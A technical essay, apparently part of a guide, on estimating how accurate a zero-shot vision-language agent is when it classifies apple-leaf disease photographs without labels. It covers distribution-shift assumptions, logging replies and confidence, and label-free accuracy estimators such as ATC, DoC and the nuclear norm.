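Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, note that label shift is a reasonable assumption where the label causes the observation, as a disease causes symptoms. It is therefore a natural candidate for leaf disease. But the assessor has to infer $p_t(y)$, the class mix of the folder, from the images, because the folder has no labels.

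Garg and colleagues use an example with two bell curves to show that the same data can support both assumptions. Their example is in symbols, and the numbers here are illustrative. Let $x$ be a single measurement from each photograph, such as how brown the leaf is. Half of the leaves in the reference set are healthy, and their $x$ values follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. For the scabbed half, the mean is +1. The classifier answers "scab" when $x$ is above 1, so it wrongly flags 2.3% of the healthy leaves and misses half of the scabbed ones, an error rate of 26.1%.

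The measurements in the new folder follow the same two curves, but now 90% come from the lower curve and 10% from the upper. The assessor knows all of this exactly and only has to choose an assumption.

| | Under label shift | Under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of scab for a leaf with $x = 0$ | 10% | 50% |
| Share of the folder with scab | 10% | 28% |
| Classifier's error rate | 7.0% | 21.6% |
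| Expected errors in 4,000 leaves | 282 | 866 |

Label shift and covariate shift both fit the measurements perfectly. Label shift may seem the more natural reading, since covariate shift would produce an exact mixture of the two old curves only by coincidence. That is a fair judgement about how orchards change, but the measurements can't confirm it.

Some classifiers have the same error rate under both assumptions. With the numbers above, a classifier that answers "scab" when $x$ is above 0 has an error rate of 15.9% under either one. Garg and colleagues miss such exceptions because of a sign error in their derivation, and state that the two rates differ for every classifier. The impossibility result still holds because it needs only one classifier for which the rates differ.

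A shift can also combine both kinds. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (Choi, 2026) studies shifts in which the images and their relation to the labels both change. Even unlimited labelled source data and unlimited new images may not be enough to tell which of several such shifts has occurred. In the simplest case, the images carry no information about the label, so the class mix can change while the distribution of images stays the same.

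The recording can also change while the leaves stay the same. A new phone camera with a warm tint would make healthy leaves look browner, much as a real outbreak might. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measured how much confusing the two kinds of cause distorts performance estimates, using customer records from a music-streaming service instead of images. The model predicted which customers would leave the service, and the researchers compared its estimated F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, with the true one.

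Reweighting under the covariate-shift assumption missed the true score by 0.01 when customers had really become less active. When a simulated database fault had set half of the activity records to zero, it missed by 0.16, which was worse than assuming that the score had not changed (0.09). A method that assumed a recording fault missed by 0.05 for the fault and 0.41 for the real change. When the fault and the real change happened together, assuming no change was more accurate than either method.

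### Why zero-shot agents need a reference set

Developers of a trained classifier can test it on labelled images held back from the same source as its training data. An assessor of a zero-shot agent usually cannot, because the supplier has not disclosed that data. However, the reweighting formulas hold for any labelled set that is related to the new images in the way they assume, even if it does not come from the training source. The assessor can therefore supply a reference set, but is then responsible for whether that relation holds.

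Convenience is a poor reason for choosing a particular labelled dataset. *Learning to Rank Pre-trained Vision-Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2024) criticises a strong earlier method for choosing among zero-shot models because it needs the whole of ImageNet, a large labelled collection of general photographs, which users often don't have. For apple leaves, ImageNet's limited relevance would be a bigger problem than getting access to it. A public set of leaf photographs is closer to the task, but the agent may have seen those photographs and their labels in training, in which case its accuracy on them could be higher than on new photographs.

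How well a model's uncertainty can be estimated also depends on what the images show. *ViLU* (2025) describes a module that predicts when a zero-shot image classifier will fail. Training the module on images of the classes it would later be used on, instead of on general web images, cut its average false positive rate across twelve datasets from 68.6% to 63.1%, but on photographs of pets the rate rose from 58.1% to 72.1%. Confidence may therefore not be equally informative on leaves and on household objects.

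The prompt has to match too, because a reference result under one prompt doesn't show how accurate the same model is under another. In *AgriPath* (2026), a study of crop-disease classification, the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a zero-shot F1 score of 2.2 out of 100 with the plainest prompt and 66.9 with a multiple-choice prompt.

### The objection that real shifts are mostly benign

Proposition 1 allows labels to depend on images in any way at all, but the diseases in an orchard are not arranged to mislead an assessor. One could reasonably object that estimates made without labels often work in practice.

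*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods of predicting performance on new data without labels for that data, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. A method counted as effective on a dataset if its ranking of the models correlated above 0.7 with their true ranking. Nine of the ten methods were effective on two sets of artificially corrupted images, and nine were effective on NICO++, where the backgrounds of the photographs change. Yu and colleagues suggest that NICO++ is easy because its shift is mostly covariate shift.

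The methods did much worse elsewhere. At least half of them were effective on only 8 of the 29 datasets. On the chest X-ray set CheXpert, most of the correlations were negative, so an assessor following the methods would have tended to prefer the worse models. Yu and colleagues attribute such failures largely to spurious correlations, shortcuts that hold in the training data but not in the new data. For example, models trained on photographs of mostly blond women and dark-haired men misclassify blond men with high confidence. CheXpert was a deliberately hard test because the researchers used only the worst-performing subgroup. All the models were trained classifiers, not prompted agents.

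Good average results can also hide large failures. Across many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the source data are also more accurate on new data, which seems to suggest that harmful shortcuts are rare. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of images on which this pattern reverses. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total. The researchers used labels to find that subset, so the result does not show how often an assessor would meet one like it by chance. But random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the reversal also held on models not used in the search.

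The benign record may also partly reflect the choice of tests. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that popular benchmarks leave out harmful shifts in spurious correlations.

The objection is therefore right about averages for some kinds of shift, and a cooperative that processes hundreds of similar folders might reasonably rely on them, but it would need labels from some of those folders to know that the average is good. For a single folder, it is another assumption about how labels depend on images to say that the shift is benign, and the agent's log can't be used to test this assumption because it looks the same whether the assumption is true or false.

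### Assumptions to write down first

According to *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), covariate shift cannot be tested directly from the observed data, but some of the assumptions used with it can be partly tested. It helps to mark whether the assessor can check each assumption below or must defend it from knowledge of the subject.

1. A named source could settle the correct class of each leaf, and there is a rule for leaves with two diseases.
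2. The listed classes cover every image in the folder. A leaf with mildew has no right answer among the four.
3. The agent attaches the usual meanings to the class names. Note what evidence rules out a swap.
4. The model version, prompt, image size and method of reading replies are the same for the reference set and the folder.
5. The agent did not train on the reference images, or the assessor can say how much that might matter.
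6. Every kind of image in the folder also occurs in the reference set, including the same growth stages, lighting and cameras.
7. The difference between the two sets is a change in the images, the class mix, the recording or some stated combination, with a reason from the orchard for thinking so.
8. Any measure that stands in for accuracy has a stated link to it. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, point out that label-free methods often leave the link between consistency and correctness implicit.
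9. The most plausible rival to the assumption in item 7 would lead to the same decision. Compute the estimate under both, and if the decisions differ, the choice between them needs labels from the folder.

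## Recording the agent's answers and its confidence

The log has to record the model, the prompt and the image size, because without them an assessor cannot check that the agent processed the reference set and the folder in the same way. It also has to keep the agent's exact replies. Most agents reply in text, which someone has to convert into a class and a confidence value before computing any measure. Choices in that conversion, such as how to treat a refusal, can change the results considerably.

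### What to log for each image

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Image file and size sent | leaf_0412.jpg, 768 × 768 | finding the leaf again, tracing failed uploads |
| Prompt version | P3, full text on file | comparing results under the same wording |
| Model version and settings | full version name, date, temperature, reasoning effort | detecting a change of model |
| Raw reply | the complete text | correcting parsing errors later |
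| Class | scab | all measures |
| Stated confidence | 0.90 | calibration, discrimination |
| Token probability | 0.71, or "not available" | a second confidence figure |
| Repeat | 2 of 4 | consistency |
| Status | answered, refused, unparseable or failed call | accounting for every image |
| Attempts | 1 | showing which replies needed a second request |

The prompt version affects confidence as well as accuracy. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that text models stated under different request formats. The correlation between two of the formats was only 0.126, below the 0.60 that the study required to call stated confidence stable. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), also on text models, found that rewording the request changed overconfidence by less than 0.10 for four of five models. These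 findings are compatible because average confidence can stay the same while the ranking of individual answers by confidence changes, and that ranking determines which leaves go to the pathologist.

A model's settings can matter as much as its name, so a log that records only the name can omit something that affects calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on text questions and ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low effort and 0.117 at standard effort.

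Keeping the agent's raw replies lets an assessor correct parsing errors, which can look like valid data, without running the agent again. In the image-degradation study by Ferdous, the parser reads up to three digits after the word "Confidence" and divides by 100. It correctly records "85" as 0.85, but it would record "0.9" as 0.

### Refusals and unparseable replies

Suppose the agent gives a usable answer for 3,600 of the 4,000 leaves and is right on 2,880 of those. It refuses the other 400 or replies in a form the parser cannot read. Dropping those 400 gives an accuracy of 80%, but the cooperative has correct classes for only 72% of its leaves. If the agent tends to refuse the difficult leaves, 80% also overstates the accuracy it would have when made to answer for every leaf.

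The effect can be much larger. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) asked six open vision-language models the same 500 questions about whether an object appears in a picture, and computed accuracy only on the replies that could be parsed. LLaVA-1.5-7B had 500 usable replies and an accuracy of 0.83. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had only 167 and an accuracy of 0.74, which is about 124 right answers. Qwen's accuracy on all 500 questions could therefore be anywhere from 25%, if all its unparsed replies were wrong, to 91%, if they were all right. The two reported accuracies aren't directly comparable because they cover different sets of questions.

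Dropping replies also makes an agent look better on measures that need no labels. If an agent says "scab" under one wording and refuses under another, its behaviour has changed, but a consistency gap computed only on pairs of usable answers leaves that image out.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues keep refusals and unparseable replies in the score, with a random answer and a confidence of 25%, the chance rate for four options. They point out that exclusion would favour models that refuse most often on hard questions. GPT-5 Nano had the highest refusal rate, 18.7%. But their rule can flatter too. A random answer at 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models scored worse than that, so each of them could have improved its average by refusing more often. A refusal also doesn't always mean that the question was hard. Most of the refusals in this test came on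 requests for a particular word from a well-known book, and the majority of those concerned copyright.

Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in their study of multimodal models, *Instinct vs. Reflection*, assign a confidence of 50 out of 100 when a reply omits a confidence score. For an agent that nearly always states 90, this rule records a formatting failure as the lowest confidence in the log.

It is safer to leave the missing value blank, record the status, and choose a rule for handling it during analysis. An assessor with labels can compute accuracy twice, once on usable answers and once with every missing answer counted as wrong. The share of missing answers belongs beside every other figure in the profile, even without labels.

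### Three ways to obtain a confidence figure

The simplest way to record an agent's confidence is to ask the agent for a number. This works with any agent that replies in text, including one available only through a chat window. The request used by ffrench-Constant and colleagues suits a four-class task because it defines 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among four options. It also asks for the answer and the number in a fixed format that a program can read.

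Token probabilities require more access. An assessor can read them from an open model running on their own hardware, or from a commercial service that returns them. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) lists OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among the services that don't, but Dang and colleagues used token probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Availability probably depends on the model, so the assessor should test whether the chosen model returns token probabilities before planning to use them.

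A class name may consist of several tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time, and studies combine their probabilities differently. Ferdous takes the ordinary mean. Pandey, Bardhan and colleagues (2026), in *Refine and Align*, take the geometric mean. For $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, these are

$$c_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad c_{\text{geo}} = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Bigr)^{1/T}.$$

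Suppose a model splits "black-rot" into three tokens with probabilities 0.60, 0.99 and 0.99, because the rest of the name is almost certain once it has written "black". The ordinary mean is 0.86 and the geometric mean 0.84, although the model gave the choice of class a probability of only 0.60. If "scab" is a single token with probability 0.60, its confidence is 0.60, so black-rot answers would look more certain merely because the name is longer. Dang and colleagues avoid this by having the model answer with one option label, such as A, B, C or D, and dividing the probability of the chosen label by the total for all the labels.

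Token probabilities can be poorly calibrated even though they come from inside the model. Pandey and colleagues tested four small vision-language models on science questions and found ECEs between 0.302 and 0.574. Phi-4-multimodal had the highest ECE and answered 76% of the questions correctly. Because confidence cannot exceed 1, overconfidence can account for at most 0.24 of its ECE, which is its error rate. The rest must come from answers that were right more often than their token probabilities implied.

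The third way is to ask the agent the same question several times and use the share of replies that give the most frequent class as its confidence. This needs no special access, but the agent must sample its replies with some randomness, since a model that always chooses the most probable token will usually repeat itself. Asking four times about each of 4,000 leaves takes 16,000 calls, and the measure is still coarse because the share can only be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

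Merdjanovska and colleagues compared all three methods on text classification with the open model Qwen3-32B and averaged the results over four datasets. Cost is relative to asking for the class alone.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number | text replies | 1.7× | 0.661 |
| Token probability | probabilities from the model | 1.0× | 0.623 |
| Agreement among four samples | text replies, with randomness | 4.0× | 0.573 |

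Asking the agent for a confidence number probably adds proportionally less computation with images than with text, since the image takes up much of the input. Repeating the question multiplies all the computation, including that spent processing the image.

None of the three methods separated right from wrong answers well in that study, and their ranking may differ elsewhere. On image questions from the benchmark MMMU-Pro, *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) found that stated confidence was competitive only for the strongest of the four models it tested. A later section discusses whether repeated answers are evidence of correctness; at this stage it is enough to log every reply separately.

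### Stated confidence and token probability on spoiled photographs

Ferdous compared the first two methods on the same predictions, using 100 food photographs and six kinds of damage (JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt and loss of resolution), each applied at three severities. With the clean originals, that made 19 conditions. Two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, answered a four-option question about each photograph in each condition, giving 3,800 predictions.

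| Condition, Qwen2-VL-2B | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Mild glare | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Severe glare | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe motion blur | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe low light | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Qwen's stated confidence hardly varied between conditions and mostly detected errors about as well as chance. Its few high AUROCs came from conditions with five errors or fewer. Token probability had an AUROC above 0.9 in 14 of the 17 conditions with errors.

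Token probability barely responded to severe low light either. Its average was only 0.057 lower than on clean photographs, and its AUROC dropped to 0.62, with a 95% interval that included chance. SmolVLM showed the same pattern. Its accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42, and its token probability had an AUROC of 0.54. It stated a readable confidence number in only one of fifteen attempts with three different prompts.

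The published accuracies imply that Qwen made about 78 errors in severe low light and about 65 in the other 18 conditions combined. More than half of its errors occurred where token probability was least useful for detecting them. The high AUROCs in other conditions are based on few errors, with only one error in each of six conditions. On the clean photographs, an AUROC of 0.92 means that the single wrong answer had a lower token probability than about 92% of the right ones.

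Ferdous also tried temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts all confidences using one fitted number. When fitted on clean photographs, it reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.090 to 0.002 on such photographs but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe low light. An assessor who corrects an agent's confidence using well-lit reference images could therefore make its calibration worse on dark ones. Ferdous recommends checking image quality, which needs no labels, before the photographs reach the model.

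The study has one author, used about 100 images per condition from one food dataset, and damaged the images with software. The near-constant confidence may also be partly due to the prompt, which included an example reply with a confidence of 85. The questions were easy because the wrong options were dishes drawn at random, which are easier to tell apart than rust and scab.

Token probability seems to separate right answers from wrong ones less well on harder questions. Zhang tested it on six open models and three visual perception benchmarks, and found AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.85 across the 18 model-benchmark pairs. Token probability is worth logging where it is available, but Ferdous's figures are a poor guide to how well it will work on leaves.

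### Stated confidence and the model's own reasoning

Logs often contain a reason beside each confidence figure, but the figure may not reflect how good the reason is. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested this on vision-language models. They replaced the model's description of the image with a different one, kept the rest of its reasoning and answer, and measured how far its distribution of confidence scores moved. For Qwen3-VL-4B, about 40% of these replacements left the distribution almost unchanged. When they hid a growing part of the reasoning, confidence fell slightly, but it rose again when they hid all of it.

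In the same study, the model's confidence just before and just after it wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" differed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases and showed no systematic fall. An assessor who reads a hesitant explanation followed by "confidence: 0.9" should not assume that the number reflects the hesitation.

*VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) tries to improve models' stated confidence through training. It trains them to state one confidence for what they see in the image and another for their reasoning about it, since a single figure cannot show which of the two went wrong. The method combines the two with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower value, so 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45. The researchers had no labels for whether the model had seen each image correctly, so they instead rewarded high visual confidence when covering most of the image changed the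 model's output a great deal and when the model's token probabilities were concentrated on few words.

The 4B model's average expected calibration error (ECE) on thirteen benchmarks fell from 0.421 to 0.098. Separating the two figures does not explain the drop, since a version trained to state both without the substitute signal had an ECE of 0.164, against 0.167 for a model trained to state one.

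Yang and colleagues also tested this trained model. It separated right from wrong answers much better than the original, with an average AUROC of 0.764 against 0.537, yet its confidence depended even less on the description of the image. Between 82% and 90% of the replacements now made almost no difference to its confidence. The likely explanation, which Yang and colleagues raise, is that a model can learn how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty without examining its reasoning on any one of them. Such a confidence figure can be useful on questions like those in training, but it is not evidence that the accompanying explanation is sound. These experiments used models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, mostly on mathematical problems with pictures. The training required 12,000 problems with known answers and access to the model itself, which users of a commercial agent do not have.

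### Measurements on frontier models

No one appears to have published measurements of the newest frontier models' stated confidence when they classify photographs. The closest is a chart-reading test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), which used models that their makers have since replaced.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3 |
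| GPT-5.6-sol | 97.1% | 97.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 84.3% | 97.8 |

GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro stated almost the same average confidence, though Gemini made 16 errors and GPT made three. Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT, but its average stated confidence was more than eight points lower. A reader going by confidence alone would have ranked Gemini level with GPT and above Fable. The test is small, with 102 scored replies per model from 34 underlying questions, and three errors are too few to show whether a model was less confident when wrong.

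On text, the better commercial models use more of the confidence scale than the small open ones. ffrench-Constant and colleagues, who left multimodal models to future work, found that Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range and was right more often when its confidence was higher. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from about the same time, mostly stated either about 25 or something between 80 and 100, and its confidence bore little relation to its accuracy. Not every model gives nearly constant confidence, so an assessor has to check the particular agent.

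### Three checks that need no labels

The first check is to count the distinct confidence values. On one dataset, Merdjanovska and colleagues found only eight from Qwen3-32B, and more than half of its replies gave exactly 95%. When they set aside the least confident 23.6% of answers, the rest were 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, they had to set aside 39.7%, because no confidence value lay in between. A pathologist with time to check only a fixed number of leaves would likewise have to choose at random among leaves with the same confidence.

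The standard deviation and the share of answers at the top of the scale show how widely an agent's stated confidences vary. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that six of seven text models stated a confidence of 95% or more in over 87% of their readable replies. The confidences of the agents in the apple-leaf study also fell within a narrow band. As with the agent that always stated 0.6, a narrow spread makes the figures of little use for choosing which leaves to review, though it doesn't prove them wrong.

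The third check is to spoil some images deliberately and see whether the agent responds. An assessor can take a few dozen leaves and run the usual prompt on four altered versions of each:

1. no image attached
2. a plain grey rectangle
3. the photograph, strongly darkened
4. the photograph with only the diseased spots blurred

If the agent receives no image, or only a grey rectangle, it should refuse to answer or state a confidence near 0.25, the chance rate for four classes. Many models do neither. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images without supplying them. The models described the missing images without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. With instructions common in evaluations, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. So if some of the 4,000 uploads failed, the log could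 contain ordinary-looking classes for leaf images that the agent never received.

When the image is removed, the agent's confidence should fall to a low level. In a test by Xiao and colleagues, the untrained Qwen3-VL-4B's average stated confidence fell from 0.926 with the image to 0.698 without it, which is still far too high for answers about a missing picture. Their trained model's average fell from 0.834 to 0.218.

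The first three versions can miss an agent that responds to a ruined photograph but pays little attention to the lesion. The blurred spots test for this. Zhang found that blurring the whole image left the token probabilities of Qwen3-VL-8B nearly unchanged on only 6% of samples, compared with about 42% when only the region relevant to the question was blurred. Across six models and three benchmarks, the share for regional blur ranged from 40% to 97%. But an unchanged answer may still be correct. On one benchmark, the fifth of samples least affected by the blur had an error rate of 15%, compared with 25% for the most affected fifth.

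Failing these checks is good evidence against using the agent's confidence, but passing them is much weaker evidence for using it. An agent that drew its confidence at random between 0.5 and 1 would pass the first two. Increasing the number of distinct confidence values can also make little difference. Merdjanovska and colleagues weighted the digits of the stated figure by their token probabilities, which increased the distinct values from at most 12 per dataset to at least 630 but raised average AUROC only from 0.661 to 0.670.

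The spoiled images show whether the agent reacts to what is in the picture, but not whether it reads the picture correctly. The agent described earlier, which swaps the names "rust" and "scab", could pass all of these checks.

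## Estimating accuracy from confidence and the spread of predicted classes

Several methods estimate accuracy from the answers and confidence scores in an unlabelled log. Each assumes something about how confidence relates to correctness on the new images, because no method can work for every kind of distribution shift. Researchers developed most of these methods for trained classifiers, which return a probability for every class. Some of the methods don't work for agents, which may return only a class and a single confidence score.

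### Average confidence and difference of confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the mean confidence over the $n$ new images:

$$\hat{a}_{\text{AC}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i.$$

Average confidence can be calculated from the log alone, but it estimates accuracy correctly only if the two match on the new images. The estimate for the ten-leaf log is 88%, which is 28 percentage points too high, and the estimate for Qwen in the apple-leaf study is 45 points too high. On a hard set of ten-option text questions, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* found that average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy.

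Difference of confidence (DoC) uses a labelled reference set to correct for this. It starts from the accuracy on the reference set, $a_{\text{ref}}$, and subtracts any fall in mean confidence between the reference set and the new images:

$$\hat{a}_{\text{DoC}} = a_{\text{ref}} - (\bar{c}_{\text{ref}} - \bar{c}_{\text{new}}).$$

Overconfidence doesn't bias the DoC estimate if it is equal on the profile and test images. In the apple-leaf study, GPT-4o's mean confidence was only 0.003 lower on the test images than on the profile images, so DoC adjusts its profile accuracy of 58.4% to an estimated 58.1% on the test images, close to the true 56.9%. This was an easy case because both sets came from the same collection. Reusing the profile accuracy unchanged would have missed by only 1.5 points.

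DoC overestimates accuracy when accuracy falls much more than confidence. When Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% to 22% on Ferdous's darkest food photographs, its mean stated confidence fell by only about 0.03, so DoC would have put its accuracy at 96%. With token probability, which fell by 0.057, the estimate would have been 93%.

### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts confident answers instead of averaging their confidence. The assessor chooses a threshold $t$ so that the share of reference answers above it equals the accuracy on the reference set. The estimate for the new images is the share of their answers above the same threshold:

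$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{ref}}}\sum_{i \in \text{ref}} \mathbb{1}[c_i > t] = a_{\text{ref}}, \qquad \hat{a}_{\text{ATC}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[c_i > t].$$

Suppose an agent is right on 400 of 500 reference leaves, an accuracy of 80%. The assessor sorts the answers by confidence and finds that 400 of them have a confidence above 0.71. In the new folder, 2,480 of the 4,000 answers have a confidence above 0.71, so the estimated accuracy there is 62%.

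The 400 reference answers above the threshold need not be the 400 right ones. If 30 of them are wrong, then 30 right answers must lie below the threshold, and the two groups cancel. On the new images they may not cancel, and the error of the estimate is the difference between them:

$$\hat{a}_{\text{ATC}} - a = \text{share wrong and above } t \;-\; \text{share right and below } t.$$

If 900 of the 2,480 confident answers are wrong and only 200 right answers fall below the threshold, the agent has 1,780 right answers and an accuracy of 44.5%, which ATC overestimates by 17.5 points.

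ATC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If an agent inflated its confidence in the same way on both sets, the threshold would rise too, and the estimate would stay the same.

Garg and colleagues show when the cancellation holds by analysing a simple classifier that relies on a real sign of the class and on a shortcut that usually accompanies it. In leaf photographs, the real sign might be a lesion and the shortcut might be the background. They prove that ATC converges on the true accuracy if the only change is how often the shortcut matches the class. ATC can overestimate accuracy if the new images lack the strongest examples of the real sign, as it might for photographs taken early in the season, before any leaf is heavily infected.

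In experiments with trained classifiers, ATC's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.8 points on newly collected and redrawn versions of ImageNet, compared with 5.8 for DoC and 6.0 for average confidence. ATC did much worse when the new images showed unfamiliar kinds of things within the same broad classes, as photos of a new apple variety would. On two such benchmarks, its average errors were 11.4 and 18.3 points, though the other methods did even worse.

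### When an agent repeats the same few numbers

ATC needs confidence scores that vary finely enough to place the threshold. For example, there may be no suitable threshold if the agent states only 0.85, 0.90 or 0.95 and is again right on 80% of the reference leaves.

| Stated confidence | Share of reference answers | Accuracy on the reference set | Share of new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 88% | 35% |
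| 0.90 | 30% | 72% | 45% |
| 0.85 | 10% | 56% | 20% |

The share of reference answers above the threshold can only be 100%, 90%, 60% or 0%, so no threshold gives the required 80%. The closest share, 90%, is 10 points too high on the reference set and gives an estimate of 80% for the new folder. The next share down, 60%, gives an estimate of 35%. An assessor could split the ties at random and count two thirds of the 0.90 answers as above the threshold. This would reproduce the 80% on the reference set and give 65% for the folder, but the result would depend on treating every 0.95 answer as right and every 0.85 answer as wrong.

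Real models produce ties like these. Merdjanovska and colleagues found the same clustering in Claude 3.7 Sonnet as in Qwen3-32B, and it persisted when they asked for confidence on a scale of 0 to 9. Weighting the stated digits by token probability reduced the share of Qwen's answers that had to be set aside to reach 98% accuracy from 39.7% to 28.1%. But an assessor who has only the predicted class and stated confidence can't apply this weighting, because it requires the token probabilities.

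Importance reweighting applies the earlier covariate-shift formula to confidence values instead of images, and ties do not affect it. The assessor takes the reference accuracy at each stated value $v$ and weights it by how common that value is among the new answers:

$$\hat{a}_{\text{RW}} = \sum_{v} \text{share}_{\text{new}}(v) \times \text{accuracy}_{\text{ref}}(v).$$

For the table above, reweighting gives 0.35 × 88% + 0.45 × 72% + 0.20 × 56% = 74.4%, compared with 78% from DoC and 91% from average confidence. Reweighting assumes that answers with a stated confidence of 0.90 are right as often in the folder as in the reference set. It would probably fail as badly as DoC on the darkest food photographs, because the stated confidences hardly changed.

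### Measuring confidence and spread together

Image damage or an unfamiliar setting can make a classifier put too many images into a few classes while it remains confident. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve measures, including several that combine confidence with the spread of predicted classes. The nuclear norm was the most accurate overall.

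The nuclear norm is computed from a table $P$ with one row for each image and one column for each class, holding the probabilities that the model assigned. It is the sum of the table's singular values, which are large in several directions when confident rows point to different classes. With $n$ images and $k$ classes, Deng and colleagues scale it as

$$\text{score} = \frac{\lVert P \rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\cdot n}}.$$

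With 4,000 leaves and four classes, an agent scores 1 if it is fully confident and divides its answers evenly among the classes. It scores 0.5 if it is fully confident but calls every leaf scab, and 0.25 if it gives every class a probability of 0.25 on every leaf.

None of these scores depends on whether the answers are right. Swapping the names "rust" and "scab" only swaps two columns of the table, which leaves the nuclear norm unchanged. The score is useful only to the extent that confidence drops or the spread narrows when accuracy falls.

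Deng and colleagues compared the measures on two tasks. For the first, they used R-squared to score how well each measure tracked one model's accuracy across many test sets. R-squared is 1 when the points lie exactly on a fitted line. For the second, they used rank correlation to score how well each measure ranked many models on one test set, where 1 means the correct order and 0 means no relationship.

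| Test | Nuclear norm | ATC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model across test sets, average R-squared | 0.984 | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| Zero-shot CLIP models only, average R-squared | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.937 |
| Many models on one test set, average rank correlation | 0.883 | 0.760 | 0.656 |
| Camelyon17 tumour images, rank correlation | 0.772 | 0.111 | 0.192 |

(The sixteen individual results behind the first row average 0.888 for ATC and 0.884 for average confidence, so these two were closer than the published averages suggest.)

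The second row averages four results, for two versions of CLIP on two sets of damaged ImageNet photographs. CLIP can classify zero-shot by comparing an image with the name of each class, which gives a probability for every class. On these models, the nuclear norm was barely better than ATC. Its advantage in the first row comes largely from a few trained classifiers on which ATC did badly, with R-squared values as low as 0.409. The CLIP results are encouraging for zero-shot use, but CLIP does not write its answers as an agent does, and the damage to the photographs was artificial.

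ATC ranked models almost perfectly on a new version of ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.994, but was nearly useless for ranking them on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images that either show a tumour or do not. Deng and colleagues attribute such failures to thresholds that no longer fit when the images change.

In *Ranked from Within*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied models more similar to the agents in this setting. They ranked more than 40 multimodal models on nine sets of questions about images. To adapt ATC to written answers, they used the probability of each answer's least probable token as its confidence. The three-token answer "black-rot" from the earlier example would then have a confidence of 0.60, instead of the 0.86 that comes from averaging.

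They found that a model's accuracy on one benchmark did not consistently predict its rank on another, and that measures based on token probability were more consistent. Similarity in question wording was also a better predictor than similarity in images of how well results carried over between benchmarks. This is another reason to use the same prompt for the reference set and the folder.

### Unequal classes

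Measures of spread give higher scores when an agent's answers are divided evenly among the classes, which is misleading when the true classes are uneven. In an orchard where every leaf has scab, a perfect and fully confident agent has a nuclear-norm score of 0.5, the same as an agent that answers "scab" whatever the image shows. If 90% of the leaves have scab and the rest are split equally among the other three classes, the perfect agent scores 0.75.

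Deng and colleagues tested this by making some ImageNet classes rarer than others. The nuclear norm remained useful while the rarest class was at least 0.4 times as frequent as the most common, but became less reliable below that ratio. The ratio in the 90% scab orchard is about 0.04. Measures based on spread alone did poorly at every level of imbalance, while average confidence and DoC continued to track accuracy.

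When classes are very uneven, a measure of spread alone can rank worse models above better ones. On one such set, of wildlife photographs, its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.415. The nuclear norm still had a rank correlation of 0.876 on that set, so uneven classes do not always make it unreliable.

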